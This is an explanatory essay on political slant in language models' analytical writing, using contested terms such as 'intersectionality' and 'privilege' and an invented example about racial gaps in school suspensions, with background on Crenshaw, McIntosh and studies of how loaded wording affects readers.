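# Political slant in the analytical writing of language models: contested terms such as "intersectionality" and "privilege"

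## What political slant in analytical text is

Political slant is a tilt towards one political side in the wording, emphasis or assumptions of a text, whether or not the text states an opinion. It matters for large language models because people ask them to explain what a statistic means, why two groups differ, or what the research on a policy found. A model can decline to take sides and still write the explanation in one side's vocabulary. Contested terms are words whose use assumes something that informed people on different political sides dispute. "Intersectionality" and "privilege" are examples, since many academics use both words as ordinary description while critics think that using either one assumes a theory.

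### Two invented answers

Suppose someone asks a model, "Why do school suspension rates differ between Black and white students?" The answer below is made up, not real model output.

> In 2021–22, Black boys made up 8 percent of American public school students and 22 percent of those suspended out of school. The gap reflects the systemic racism built into school discipline. Because of white privilege, teachers punish some children for behavior they excuse in others. Research attributes 46 percent of the gap to differences in how schools treat and support students who behave alike. An intersectional lens reveals that Black girls carry a double burden.

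Here is an equally slanted answer in right-coded terms, also invented.

> Black boys made up 8 percent of American public school enrollment in 2021–22 and 22 percent of the students suspended out of school. The gap reflects the family breakdown that students bring into the classroom. Because of a victimhood culture, students learn to blame teachers for the results of their own conduct. Black students are 2.2 times as likely as white students to be involved in school fights. A colorblind lens reveals that schools punish behavior, not race.

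It is unknown how often current models write like either of these. Many studies measure the political lean of models, but none appears to count these particular words in current models' output.

### Four different faults

A factual error is the simplest problem such an answer can have. Both answers open with the same figures, which are correct. Najarro (2025), in *What the Latest Civil Rights Data Show About Racial Disparities in Schools*, reported them from a federal data collection that covers more than 17,000 school districts, and Mehta (2026), in *5 things civil rights data says about public schools*, described the disparities in the newest release as still stark. If either answer had given the share of suspensions as 32 percent, anyone could have looked up the number and corrected it.

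A stated opinion is different and easy to see. Examples are "Schools should stop suspending children for defiance" and "Schools have gone soft on discipline and ought to suspend more." A reader who sees "should" or "ought to" knows that someone is recommending something and can discount it. Neither invented answer makes an explicit recommendation, but that doesn't make them unbiased by the standard that OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, applies to its own models. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided framing and selective evidence as bias "even when individual facts are correct".

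Both answers select their evidence one-sidedly. The 46 percent in the left-coded answer comes from *Unpacking the Drivers of Racial Disparities in School Suspension and Expulsion*, which compared three possible sources of the gap: the sorting of Black and white students into different schools, differences in behavior, and differences in how schools treat and support students who behave similarly. The 46 percent is the share of the gap attributed to the third source. More than half of the gap must therefore have other sources, but the left-coded answer doesn't mention the other two possibilities.

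The number about fights in the right-coded answer comes from an article in the magazine Education Next. It argued that if Black students are 2.2 times as likely as white students to get into fights and 3 times as likely to be suspended, behavior might explain close to three quarters of the gap. That estimate is generous, because if the white rate is 1, the excess to explain is 2, and fights would account for 1.2 of it, or 60 percent. The article also described a Louisiana study of fights between Black and white students, in which the Black students were 1.6 percentage points more likely to get the longer suspension. The difference is small, but it counts against the claim that "schools punish behavior, not race", and the right-coded answer omits it.

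A longer answer that cites research could still be slanted in the same way. At the end of 2018, the US Department of Education revoked Obama-era guidance meant to reduce suspensions. A key study behind the decision had concluded that differences in behavior explained the racial gap in suspensions. Huang (2020), in *Prior problem behaviors do not account for the racial suspension gap*, reanalyzed the same national survey of children and attributed that result mainly to sample selection bias, which arises when the cases left in an analysis do not represent the whole group. The gap persisted in every alternative model Huang tried. A writer could slant an answer without saying anything false by citing only the original study, or by citing Huang without mentioning that behavior is still a possible explanation.

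Suppose someone adds the data on fights and the sorting between schools to the left-coded answer but leaves in the phrase "because of white privilege". The answer would then report the whole dispute but still use a contested term as if it were settled. This remaining fault can occur without any of the others. Conversely, an answer in plain English can cite only the studies that suit one side. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two faults in its catalog of 38 techniques by which a model can favor a side while appearing objective. It lists cherry-picking under the selection of information, and the labeling of issues, as in "undocumented immigrant" versus "illegal alien", under framing.

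Calling a term contested does not imply that the theory behind it is true or false. Systemic racism may turn out to explain much of the suspension gap, and so may family circumstances. The two answers are open to criticism because they present a conclusion as a description. For this example, the think tank Brookings separates fact from interpretation in about the right place in *discipline disparities and discrimination in schools*, which calls the gap itself "essentially undisputed" and its interpretation "bitterly disputed".

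### Framing and presupposition in a single sentence

The usual academic definition of framing comes from *Framing* (Entman, 1993). To frame is to select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. One sentence can do several of these things, and it can suggest a remedy without arguing for it. "The gap reflects the systemic racism built into school discipline" locates the problem in institutions, names racism as the cause, condemns it, since "racism" is not a neutral word, and suggests school reform as the remedy. "The gap reflects the family breakdown that students bring into the classroom" places the cause outside the school and suggests that the remedy lies with parents, churches or welfare policy.

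Frames can change what people choose. Entman describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. The safer program was chosen by 72 percent of people when they were told that 200 would be saved, but by 22 percent when the same program was described as leaving 400 to die. Entman also cites the sociologist William Gamson's observation that a single term such as "affirmative action" can convey a whole frame, and that once such a term is standard, a writer who uses another one risks sounding less credible. Entman cautions that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anyone, because readers bring frames of their own.

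A presupposition is a claim that a sentence takes for granted instead of asserting. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (2025) explains that particular words and constructions, which linguists call triggers, introduce presuppositions. A quick way to find a presupposition is to negate the sentence and see what it still takes for granted. "The gap does not reflect the systemic racism built into school discipline" rejects the explanation but still grants that school discipline has systemic racism built into it. The trigger is the word "the". The right-coded sentence likewise still takes the family breakdown for granted when negated. A reader can therefore disagree with either sentence and still accept its presupposition.

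Verbs can do this too. In *Linguistic Models for Analyzing and Detecting Biased Language*, Recasens, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Jurafsky examined changes that Wikipedia editors made to remove bias, including the replacement of "revealed" with "indicated". "Reveal" presupposes that what follows is true, so "an intersectional lens reveals that Black girls carry a double burden" treats the burden as a fact. Recasens and colleagues consider a verb of this kind biased when only people with a specific viewpoint accept the claim after it. The verb is harmless when everyone accepts the claim, as in "Federal data reveal that Black boys were 22 percent of those suspended." Nouns need the same scrutiny, since contested labels may carry presuppositions of their own, as Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) note in *Framing the Narrative* about the word pairs in their experiments.

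A writer can use a strong frame honestly by stating it. *Interventions to Address Racism in Disciplinary Actions in K-12 Schools*, a systematic review, defines racism at the start, distinguishes it from measurable disparities, and explicitly treats it as "the underlying cause of these disparities". A reader who disagrees can see which assumption to dispute. The left-coded answer makes the same assumption but only implies it, through a noun phrase.

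Flagging a term goes further than declaring a frame, because the writer also tells the reader that the term is disputed. The writer can do this by defining the term, attributing it to those who use it, or giving the rival account. "What some researchers call systemic racism" is a minimal example. Quotation marks alone are a poor substitute because they tend to read as a sneer. Phan and colleagues list scare quotes among their techniques of covert bias, and OpenAI's evaluation penalizes a model for putting them around a user's own words.

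### Why analysis is the hard case

Someone who asks for a persuasive essay expects persuasion, but someone who asks why suspension rates differ is asking for a cause. "Systemic racism" and "family breakdown" both name causes, so a model that uses either term before presenting any evidence has already answered the question, and the evidence that follows reads as illustration. Because the text doesn't appear to contain an opinion, the reader sees nothing to discount.

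Journalism has long had this problem. Entman argues that reporters can follow every rule of objective reporting and still convey one dominant frame, and that scattering a few opposing facts through a story is not the same as challenging it. The point also applies to a model's answer that ends with "some critics disagree".

Readers are also bad at spotting which word makes a sentence biased. Recasens and colleagues took 230 Wikipedia sentences in which an editor had removed bias by changing a single word, and asked ten online workers to find the biased word in each one. The workers succeeded 30 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for random guessing. They did worst on the kind of word at issue here, terms that are one-sided within a particular topic. Those terms were also the most common type in a sample of 100 edits, at 38 percent. The workers were untrained, and the score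 probably understates their ability somewhat because it counted only the word that the editor had changed. But a person reading a chatbot's answer gets no warning to look for a biased word.

A single answer may not be enough to show that a model is slanted. Phan and colleagues point out that each rhetorical choice is defensible by itself, and that the bias shows only in aggregate, when the same model treats matching topics from the two sides differently. For example, a model has a slant if it repeatedly uses "privilege" without attribution but always introduces "family breakdown" with "what conservatives call".

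### How developers make a model

Developers start with a base model, trained only to predict text from a very large collection. The base model picks up the collection's vocabulary, including which words tend to appear near which subjects. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. Developers show it example answers to imitate, then have it write its own and reward the better ones, so whatever earns reward becomes more frequent. People can score the answers, and so can another model using written criteria. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company trains Claude by rewarding responses that come closer to a set of written traits, one of which is to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal.

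The last layer is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation begins. It changes the model's behavior without retraining. Anthropic uses its system prompt to ask Claude, among other things, to choose neutral terms over politically loaded ones where possible, and concedes that this method is not foolproof. A phrase such as "white privilege" could enter an answer at any of these stages or come from the user's question, and the finished sentence would look the same in every case.

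### The order of work

Several steps have to come before changing a model's training or its prompt, for example by adding a line to the system prompt that bans a few words. Somebody must first decide which terms are contested, and a list drawn up by one side will include only the other side's vocabulary. The second step is to describe a fair answer to the suspension question, so that there is a standard to measure against. The measurement must then cover enough answers to show a pattern and hold left-coded and right-coded terms to the same test. The last step is to find the cause, because a habit learned from the base model's text, a habit that the rewards strengthened and a word borrowed from the user call for different treatment.

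After the change, the measurements need repeating, and they should cover more than the problem the change was meant to fix. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions, the model's rhetoric became more balanced across opposing topics, but its answers became less helpful by about the same amount.

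## What "intersectionality" and "privilege" claim, and who disputes them

The term "intersectionality" comes from a 1989 article by the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. She built the article partly around a May 1976 ruling by a federal judge in St. Louis against five Black women who had sued General Motors (GM) and their union over layoffs. An essay that a women's studies scholar wrote around 1989 popularized "privilege" in the sense used here. Both words now cover far more than they did then, and people who argue over them are often arguing about different claims.

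### The General Motors case

The layoffs followed a rule that was neutral on paper. GM's agreement with the union required it to dismiss the newest workers first. Nearly all the Black women at the plant were new because of GM's earlier hiring practices, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., St. Louis* (1977). Until May 1970 GM kept women off the assembly line, except in areas where it could send them home after nine hours without stopping production. The company blamed state laws that limited women's working hours and kept them away from moving machinery. It employed some women in the cushion room, which made seats and upholstery, but none of them was Black. Before 1970 the plant's only Black female employee was a janitor. GM hired 6 Black women there in 1970, 11 in 1971, none in 1972 and 137 in 1973. In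 January 1974 a recession led GM to cut the workforce by about a quarter, from 8,561 to 6,378. It laid off every Black woman in production but kept the janitor.

In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors Assembly Div., Etc* (1976), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri considered the complaint's sex and race claims separately. Because GM had hired women before the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the court saw no past sex discrimination that the seniority system could prolong. It thought the race claim belonged with another suit already pending against the company. It refused to let the women combine the two claims, reasoning that this would give them a "super-remedy" Congress had not intended, and that creating new protected classes by combining existing ones would open a "Pandora's box".

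Crenshaw (1989) pointed out in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* that the women GM had hired in those years were white. An employer can hire white women and Black men and still turn away every Black woman, and a court that checks sex alone and then race alone will find no discrimination. Crenshaw added in a footnote that white men who sue for reverse discrimination also combine race and sex, since neither white women nor Black men share their complaint. She found no court that had rejected their claims for combining the two.

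The ruling is less representative of American courts' views than later retellings suggest. The Eighth Circuit wrote that it did "not subscribe entirely" to the lower court's reasoning. After two new Supreme Court opinions, it upheld part of the result on other grounds and reversed the rest. Crenshaw also acknowledged that other courts, including the Fifth Circuit in 1980, had held that the law does protect Black women as such. Whatever one thinks of the theory, it is inaccurate to state flatly that American courts do not recognize such claims.

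In a second case Crenshaw discussed, against Hughes Helicopters, a court refused to let a Black woman represent all female employees because she had complained of discrimination "only as a Black female". In a third, against the drug maker Travenol, Black women won a race case but could not win anything for Black men. Crenshaw raised the objection that she thus seemed to be complaining both that courts treated Black women the same as everyone else and that courts treated them as different. She answered with the image that gave the theory its name. Traffic at an intersection flows in several directions, and cars from any or all of them can hit a person standing there. Similarly, Black women may suffer what white women suffer, what Black men suffer, both, or something that neither group experiences.

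### McIntosh's list

Peggy McIntosh, associate director of the Wellesley College Center for Research on Women, had noticed that men there and elsewhere would admit that women were disadvantaged but not that men were "overprivileged". In *White Privilege and Male Privilege* (1988), she applied the same idea to race and listed 46 everyday conditions that she could count on as a white woman and that her African American colleagues in the same building mostly could not. She could shop without store detectives following her, be late for a meeting without anyone putting it down to her race, and buy bandages in "flesh" color that more or less matched her skin.

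McIntosh called the paper a record of personal observations, "not a scholarly analysis", and wrote that the list was not meant to generalize. The paper reached a wider public through an excerpt with a shorter list, published in the magazine Peace and Freedom (McIntosh, 1989). Trainers and researchers have since used the items as if they described white Americans in general.

McIntosh also came to doubt the word "privilege", because it sounded like a favored state that everyone must want and the list mixed very different things. Everybody should have decent neighbors and a court that ignores their race, but nobody should have permission to ignore less powerful people. Finding one's staple foods in every supermarket may only reflect belonging to a numerical majority. McIntosh proposed to separate advantages that society should extend to everyone from "conferred dominance", which it should end.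 Everyday use of the word has mostly dropped that distinction.

### Description, explanation and judgement

In the store detective example, someone may use "white privilege" as a description, meaning that detectives follow white shoppers less often than Black ones, which an observer could check. Someone may also use it as an explanation, meaning that detectives behave this way because American institutions and habits favor white people as a group. Or they may use it to make a moral judgement, that the white shopper enjoys something unearned and owes some effort to end it. McIntosh made all three claims, the last as a question: "Having described it, what will I do to lessen or end it?"

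"Intersectionality" also combines a description, an explanation and a judgement. The description is that separate figures for women and for Black people can hide what happens to Black women. Few informed people deny this, because an average can differ from the figure for every group within it. The explanation is that racism and sexism interact to produce the hidden result, which needs evidence in each case. The judgement is Crenshaw's view that feminist and antiracist movements had been organized around their better-off members and should rethink their whole framework, starting from people who face several disadvantages at once. Many people who accept the description reject that program.

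Americans disagree about even the descriptive claim behind "privilege", stated without that word. In a Pew survey cited by Quarles and Bozarth (2022) in *How the term "white privilege" affects participation, polarization, and content*, 89 percent of Black respondents, 74 percent of Hispanic respondents and 47 percent of white respondents said that white people benefit a great deal or a fair amount from advantages that Black people lack. Evidence can still settle the claim one domain at a time. Proof that store detectives follow Black shoppers more often, for instance, would not show that white people also have an advantage in hiring or in court.

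Analytical prose can go wrong when a writer uses the same noun for more than one of these claims within a paragraph. The writer shows a gap, calls it "privilege", and two sentences later treats privilege as the gap's cause. The phrase "because of white privilege" in the invented answer on school suspensions is an example of this error.

### Can anyone test intersectionality?

Intersectionality allows that Black women may fare like white women, like Black men, like both or like neither. The theory therefore seems to fit any result, and critics can fairly ask what would count against it. Scholars who work with the concept have also noticed this looseness. The law text *Intersectionality* cites Crenshaw's article alongside Kathy Davis's 2008 article *Intersectionality as Buzzword*.

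Defenders can answer that Crenshaw was making a legal argument about which complaints a court should hear, and that each complaint is then testable, for example by checking whether GM had Black women in the cushion room. That answer works for a lawsuit but less well for Crenshaw's broader statement that the intersectional experience is "greater than the sum of racism and sexism", because how to calculate that sum is ambiguous.

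Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm promotes 20 percent of its white men in a year, 14 percent of its Black men and 12 percent of its white women. Compared with white men, the rate is 6 percentage points lower for Black men and 8 points lower for white women. If these differences add, the expected rate for Black women is 20 − 6 − 8 = 6 percent. The same differences can be expressed as ratios, with Black men promoted at 0.7 times the white men's rate and white women at 0.6 times. If the ratios multiply, the expected rate for Black women is 20 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.4 percent. If the firm actually promotes 7 percent of its Black women, that is above the first expected rate and below the second. Two competent analysts could therefore disagree about whether Black women there face anything beyond racism plus sexism, without either making a mistake. A claim of an "intersectional effect" means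 little unless the writer says which baseline it departs from.

Small numbers cause a further difficulty. In the Hughes case, the court limited the plaintiff to statistics on Black women, and promoting only two of them would have brought the company up to the expected figure. Crenshaw thought this unjust because the figures for all women showed a large disparity. The same difficulty arises whenever an analyst defines a group more narrowly, because data on fewer people provide weaker evidence for or against a disparity.

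### Privilege, or the absence of a disadvantage?

If police stop Black drivers without cause and leave white drivers alone, one can call the white drivers privileged or the Black drivers wronged. Both wordings describe the same difference in treatment, but from different baselines. "Privilege" makes ordinary decent treatment look like a bonus, which suggests that somebody should give it up, while "discrimination" makes it the norm, which suggests that the police should extend it. Critics who prefer "discrimination" can still accept that the stops happen. They can also cite McIntosh, who thought many items on her list were things "one would want for everyone in a just society".

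The argument for the term "privilege" is that talking only about disadvantage hides the corresponding advantage. McIntosh had been taught that racism holds others back, but not that it also puts white people ahead. Crenshaw's footnote on white male plaintiffs gives this argument some support. Courts treated Black women's claims as a strange hybrid and white men's as ordinary, although both combined race and sex. Crenshaw explained this by saying that white men were the unspoken norm. The word also fits some cases well. Someone whose employer hires through a club that admits only white members has an advantage, and correcting this means taking that advantage away.

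### Race against class

A second line of criticism comes from the left. The writer Lambert Strether, in Naked Capitalism's *Lessons about White Privilege, Social Liberal Backlash, and Trump 2.0* (2019), accepts that racism is real and wants universal programs such as Medicare for All. Strether argues that lessons in privilege leave professional-class Democrats indifferent to the white working class, whose members were dying in large numbers from suicide, alcohol and drugs. On this view, "white privilege" groups an unemployed man in a dying town with a banker and draws attention away from wages.

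The criticism that these ideas ignore class applies less to the founding texts than to the slogans. Crenshaw pictured a basement where all people disadvantaged by race, sex, class, age or disability stood on one another's shoulders. McIntosh tried to pick conditions that depended more on color than on class, and admitted that the two were "intricately intertwined". A defender would add that being white can give a poor man an advantage over a poor Black man without making him well off. This is coherent, but "privileged" on its own doesn't normally mean "better placed than a similar Black person", so a poor white reader who takes it to mean "you have had it easy" is reading the word in its ordinary sense.

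### Individuals and groups

In *White Privilege*, the short version of the essay, McIntosh wrote that she was taught to see racism "only in individual acts of meanness" and not in "invisible systems". Many conservatives and classical liberals explain unequal outcomes mainly by what people and families do, rather than by such systems. They think that a system nobody can observe directly explains too much too easily. Social psychologists call explanations based on systems external attributions and those based on what people do internal attributions, and study what pushes people towards one or the other. *Black Poverty Leads White Americans to Blame Racial Inequality on Black Americans* combined two national surveys with an experiment on 1,036 white Americans, and reports that exposure to Black poverty makes internal attributions more common.

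The GM layoffs show why neither kind of explanation is enough. Emma DeGraffenreid lost her job because GM had hired her in June 1973 and dismissed recent hires first. No manager in 1974 needed to bear her any ill will. Nearly every Black woman at the plant was a recent hire because of GM's hiring record, which no individual could have changed by working harder. The state laws GM cited in its defense explain the shortage of women on the line, but not why the women in the cushion room included no Black women.

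Explanations of group differences go wrong when someone applies them to a single person. White Americans are better off than Black Americans on average, but millions of white people are worse off than the average Black person. The reverse mistake is to treat one person's success despite disadvantages as proof that everyone had the same chances.

### What the words do to readers

In April 2013 the Associated Press (AP), a news agency whose copy many American papers reprint, stopped using "illegal immigrant", which created a natural test of a political label's effect. *Persuasion through Slanted Language* (Djourelova, 2023) compared places whose local media relied heavily on AP copy with places whose media did not, before and after the change. According to the American Economic Association's *The power of word choice* (2023), a county one standard deviation more exposed to AP copy ended up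 0.8 percentage points less supportive of tighter border security, about 2 percent of the gap between Republicans and Democrats. The effect was concentrated among self-described moderates with less exposure to immigrants. It did not extend to views on health care or gay marriage, and it disappeared when Djourelova used the circulation of Reuters, a rival agency that had not changed its language at the time, instead of exposure to AP copy.

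So one label, repeated for years in ordinary news, moved opinion slightly. But when the AP dropped the label, it mostly stopped mentioning legal status rather than using a gentler phrase, so we cannot tell from the study whether losing the harsh word or losing the information mattered more.

For "white privilege" the evidence comes from an experiment, and the effects are much larger. Quarles and Bozarth asked 478 American residents whether colleges should rename buildings named after people who actively supported "racial inequality" or, in the other version, "white privilege". They recruited the respondents through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Among white respondents, using "white privilege" cut support for renaming from 48 to 24 percent and raised opposition from 29 to 41 percent. Among respondents of other races, support was 42 percent in both versions.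 White supporters of renaming were also less willing to post their view when the question said "white privilege". An online forum made up of the people likely to reply would therefore have had seven supporters for every two opponents with "racial inequality", but equal numbers of each with "white privilege".

A further experiment gave 446 people a choice between the renaming question and one about student loans. Only about a third picked renaming. Among the white participants who did, support fell from 54 to 38 percent, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

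Supporting "racial inequality" and supporting "white privilege" are not quite the same offense, so these figures may partly reflect respondents answering a different question rather than reacting to a word. The researchers also found more "low-quality" replies to the "white privilege" version, 37 percent against 22 percent among white respondents in the first experiment, but they counted any reply that attacked the question's wording as low quality, even if it explained why the phrase was loaded.

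Erin Cooley and colleagues, in *Complex intersections of race and class* (2019), tested the idea with a short lesson. Participants read four of McIntosh's items and listed two privileges of their own. They then read about Kevin, a poor New Yorker raised by a single mother and living on welfare, described as white to some readers and Black to others. Pacific Standard's *Talking About White Privilege Can Reduce Liberals' Sympathy for Poor White People* gives the sample sizes as 484 people in the first study and 650 in the second, where roughly half did not receive the lesson. Among social liberals, the lesson did not raise sympathy for the Black Kevin. It lowered sympathy for the white Kevin and was associated with a greater tendency to blame him for his poverty. Social conservatives showed about the same, fairly low sympathy in every condition. Even after the lesson, liberals were no harder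 on the white Kevin than conservatives were.

The researchers thought that liberals had applied a fact about the average white person to every white person, the same error described above. Cooley still defends such lessons. In VICE's *The Disturbing Thing I Learned Studying White Privilege and Liberals*, Cooley reports further studies, then unpublished, in which the lessons made both liberals and conservatives more likely to perceive racism when police shoot Black men. Part of the dispute is whether that change is a gain in accuracy or a shift in political outlook. The treatment consisted of a reading and a writing exercise, which is much more exposure than seeing the phrase once in a chatbot's answer.

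None of these experiments used the word "intersectionality", and none used text written by a language model.

### How to judge whether a term is contested

Researchers often settle this by inspection. For their experiments on language models, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had a model propose pairs of rival terms and then checked that the pairs looked right. That is reasonable when the pairs are as familiar as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Someone who has to defend a list to people from both parties needs reasons, and can find most of them by answering four questions.

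Four questions help assess whether a term is politically slanted. The first is what a person must believe to use it in earnest, and whether informed people on some political side deny that. The second is who uses the term and who avoids it. The third is whether a rival term exists for the same thing. Journalist's Resource's *"Illegal," "undocumented," "unauthorized"* mentions the pair "amnesty" and "a path to citizenship", for instance. The fourth is whether there is evidence that the term changes readers' judgements.

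The question about presupposition should decide whether a term is contested, because it states the definition of a contested term. Answers to the other questions are clues, and each can mislead. Parties may use different words because only one of them has stopped using the standard name. The American Economic Association's article pairs the Republican "death tax" with the Democratic "estate tax", but "estate tax" is the tax's legal name. In other pairs, both terms are loaded. For example, "gun safety" is no more neutral than "gun control" if the policy under discussion is a ban.

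Usage also doesn't always follow party lines. The media-rating company AllSides found that the left-wing Daily Beast had used "illegal crossers" and that two right-leaning outlets occasionally used "undocumented", though they used "illegal" far more often. Usage also changes over time. In the most Democratic states, Google searches for "illegal" immigrants outnumbered searches for "undocumented" ones by 2 to 1 in 2020 and by 3 to 1 in 2024, according to Mother Jones' *Anti-Immigrant Language Is Rising*. A list of contested terms should state the date and country it applies to.

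The table applies the questions to eight terms as Americans use them now.

| Term | What a speaker takes for granted | Who uses it and who avoids it | Rival wording | Measured effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| intersectionality | Overlapping systems of oppression shape people's lives | Academics and younger progressives; conservatives mostly use it to criticize it | "combined effects of race and sex" | Unknown |
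| white privilege | Decent treatment of white people is an unearned advantage | Progressives and diversity trainers; conservatives and some socialists avoid it | "discrimination against Black people" | White support for renaming buildings halved in one experiment |
| systemic racism | Institutions cause racial gaps, and this counts as racism | Progressives and many academics; many conservatives reject it | "racial disparities" | Unknown |
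| undocumented immigrant | What the person lacks is paperwork | Democrats and advocates; many Republicans avoid it | "illegal immigrant", "unauthorized immigrant" | Not tested separately |
| illegal alien | Breaking immigration law defines the person | Republicans and some officials; Democrats and advocates avoid it | "undocumented immigrant" | Small effect for the close variant "illegal immigrant" |
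| death tax | The government taxes people for dying | Republicans; Democrats avoid it | "estate tax" | Unknown |
| gender ideology | Ideas about gender identity form a doctrine, not a finding or an experience | Conservatives and some feminists; transgender people and their allies reject it | "gender identity" | Unknown |
| woke | Varied progressive positions form one excessive attitude | Mostly critics on the right, and some on the left | "socially progressive" | Unknown |

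All eight terms are contested, for different reasons. The objection to "illegal alien" is partly grammatical. The campaign that persuaded the AP to drop "illegal immigrant" argued that "illegal" can describe actions but not people, according to Define American's *The Language of Immigration Reporting*. Pew Research Center (2013) reported that the AP and the Los Angeles Times thought "illegal immigrant" was imprecise and too broad a label for a large group. The conservative Media Research Center called the AP's new policy "politically-correct mumble", as Nonprofit Quarterly's *AP Stylebook Under Fire for Rejecting Term Illegal Immigrant* reports. Defenders of the older phrase can also point out that federal law uses "alien" for a noncitizen. They are right that "undocumented" makes an offense sound like a paperwork problem, and their opponents' criticisms of "illegal alien" are also right.

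The meaning of "woke" has changed the most. Black Americans used it to praise people alert to racial injustice, but most people who use it now intend an insult. People on both sides of the political divide now use it. In the comments under the Naked Capitalism post, Strether, who is not a conservative, agreed that "woke" could be substituted for "social liberal".

Many of these words have uses that nobody disputes. A lawyer's duty of silence is a privilege, and "intersectionality" is the correct name for Crenshaw's argument. The test therefore applies to a word as used in a sentence, and a list of words alone will always flag some undisputed uses.

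### Using a word and mentioning it

Writers use a term when they describe the world with it, and mention it when they discuss the term itself or what somebody else said. The College Fix's *Do White Privilege Trainings Actually Accomplish Anything*, an article on a conservative news site, refers to trainings about "so-called 'white privilege'". The wording distances the site from the phrase, but a search for the phrase would count the article alongside a diversity manual. The same applies to "gender ideology" in an article that attacks the concept.

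Adding a clause that denies the thing exists usually shows whether a writer is using a term or only mentioning it. If the sentence then contradicts itself, the writer was using the term. "Teachers attended a session on white privilege, which does not exist" is consistent, so the writer was only mentioning the phrase. "Because of white privilege, which does not exist, teachers punish some children more" contradicts itself, so the writer was using it.

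A writer can endorse a contested idea while appearing only to report on it. Pacific Standard's report on Cooley's research is about the harm that talk of white privilege may do, but it introduces the phrase as "a recognition that" white Americans enjoy certain inherent advantages. People can only recognize what is true, so the writer has endorsed the idea, where "a belief that" would have left open whether it is true.

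Studies of loaded language are prone to the same mistake. Define American, an immigrant advocacy group, worked with researchers at MIT to track labels such as "illegal immigrant" in four large newspapers and found that their use rose from 2014 to 2018. It also reported that the newspapers were quoting more people from groups it calls extremist and anti-immigrant. An editor would have to fix a newspaper's own use of "illegal immigrants" differently from its quotation of a senator who uses the term, because the first is a choice of words and the second is a choice of sources. Define American itself uses a contested term when it calls the labels "dehumanizing".

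## Setting the standard for a fair analysis

A writer can keep a contested term, define it, attribute it to the people who use it, give the rival account beside it, or replace it with plainer words. The fair choice depends mainly on what the sentence is about. A writer needs the word "intersectionality" to explain Crenshaw's work, but can usually explain suspension rates without it.

### Five ways to handle a contested term

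The table applies each choice to the same claim about school suspensions.

| Choice | Resulting sentence |
|---|---|
| Keep | Systemic racism produces part of the gap. |
| Define | Systemic racism, meaning rules and habits that disadvantage Black students whatever anyone intends, produces part of the gap. |
| Attribute | Some education researchers attribute part of the gap to systemic racism. |
| Give the rival account | Some education researchers attribute part of the gap to systemic racism, and others attribute it to differences in behavior. |
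| Replace | Schools treat Black and white students who behave alike differently, and this produces part of the gap. |

Keeping the bare term is right when the term itself is the subject. An analysis of Crenshaw's article that used only the phrase "the combined effects of race and sex" would misreport it, because Crenshaw thought that the experience of Black women could exceed the sum of the two. Readers also wouldn't know which word to search for. A history of the campaign to repeal the estate tax needs "death tax" for the same reasons. The bare term is a problem in a sentence about the world, such as the one in the table, because using it there assumes a cause before giving any evidence.

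Writers can define a word like "privilege" to make clear whether they are using it to describe, explain or judge. But a definition does harm if it settles the dispute by itself. If a writer defines systemic racism as any lasting racial gap in outcomes, the suspension gap counts as systemic racism whatever its cause. Readers may also slip back into a word's ordinary meaning, and three paragraphs later take "privileged" to mean "well off".

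Attribution lets a writer report a belief without adopting it, as long as the writer specifies who holds it. "Some say" could refer to two bloggers or to most of a profession. Attribution can also cast doubt on an undisputed fact, as in "what the Department of Education calls 22 percent". The Ideological Turing Test, which Anthropic includes in its list of ideal behaviors for Claude, is a good check on wording. A description of a view passes if the people who hold the view would recognize and support it. "Some people blame white teachers for everything" fails that test as a summary of the theory of systemic racism.

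Presenting the rival account is the most useful approach for readers who want to make up their own minds, but it takes the most space. It misleads them when the writer picks a weak version of that account, or when one of the two accounts has little evidence behind it.

Replacing a contested term with a plain phrase is usually best for reporting a finding, since the plain phrase tends to be closer to what researchers measured. But replacement can lose information. When the AP stopped using "illegal immigrant", it also mostly stopped mentioning legal status. Replacement can also misreport a source. If a paper attributes a gap to systemic racism and a summary mentions only "racial disparities", the summary omits the paper's main claim.

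These considerations suggest a standard for a model whose user has given no political cue. When a contested term is itself the subject, the model should keep it and make clear whose term it is. Otherwise, the model should state the finding in the plainest accurate words. It should add the contested term only if readers need to know that people explain the finding that way, and should then define the term, attribute it and mention any rival explanation supported by serious evidence. The same standard should apply to contested terms from the left and the right.

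### The suspension answer, rewritten

Here is the left-coded answer on suspensions rewritten to that standard. Like the original, it is invented.

> In 2021–22, Black boys made up 8 percent of American public school students and 22 percent of those given out-of-school suspensions. Researchers disagree about the causes. One study, which also examined differences in behavior and the sorting of students into different schools, attributed 46 percent of the gap between Black and white students to differences in how schools treat and support students who behave alike. Black students are 2.2 times as likely as white students to be involved in school fights, which may account for part of the gap. Some researchers describe the difference in treatment as systemic racism, meaning that school rules and habits disadvantage Black students regardless of what teachers intend. Others put more weight on behavior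 and on circumstances outside school. These figures don't show whether Black girls face a problem that Black boys and white girls do not.

The revision keeps the opening figures because nobody disputes them. In the original, the claim that the gap "reflects the systemic racism built into school discipline" came next. It now follows the evidence, with a definition and an attribution, so readers can reject it without first having to notice that the text presupposes it.

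The revision omits "because of white privilege." The original sentence's claim that schools respond differently to similar behavior can be checked, and the 46 percent figure already covers it. The rest was a moral judgement and a claim about whom teachers punish, which is narrower than what the study estimated.

"Research attributes" became "One study attributed" because the original made a single estimate sound like a consensus. A real answer should also name the study and replace "some researchers" and "others" with names. The new sentences on behavior and on sorting between schools correct the one-sided selection of evidence.

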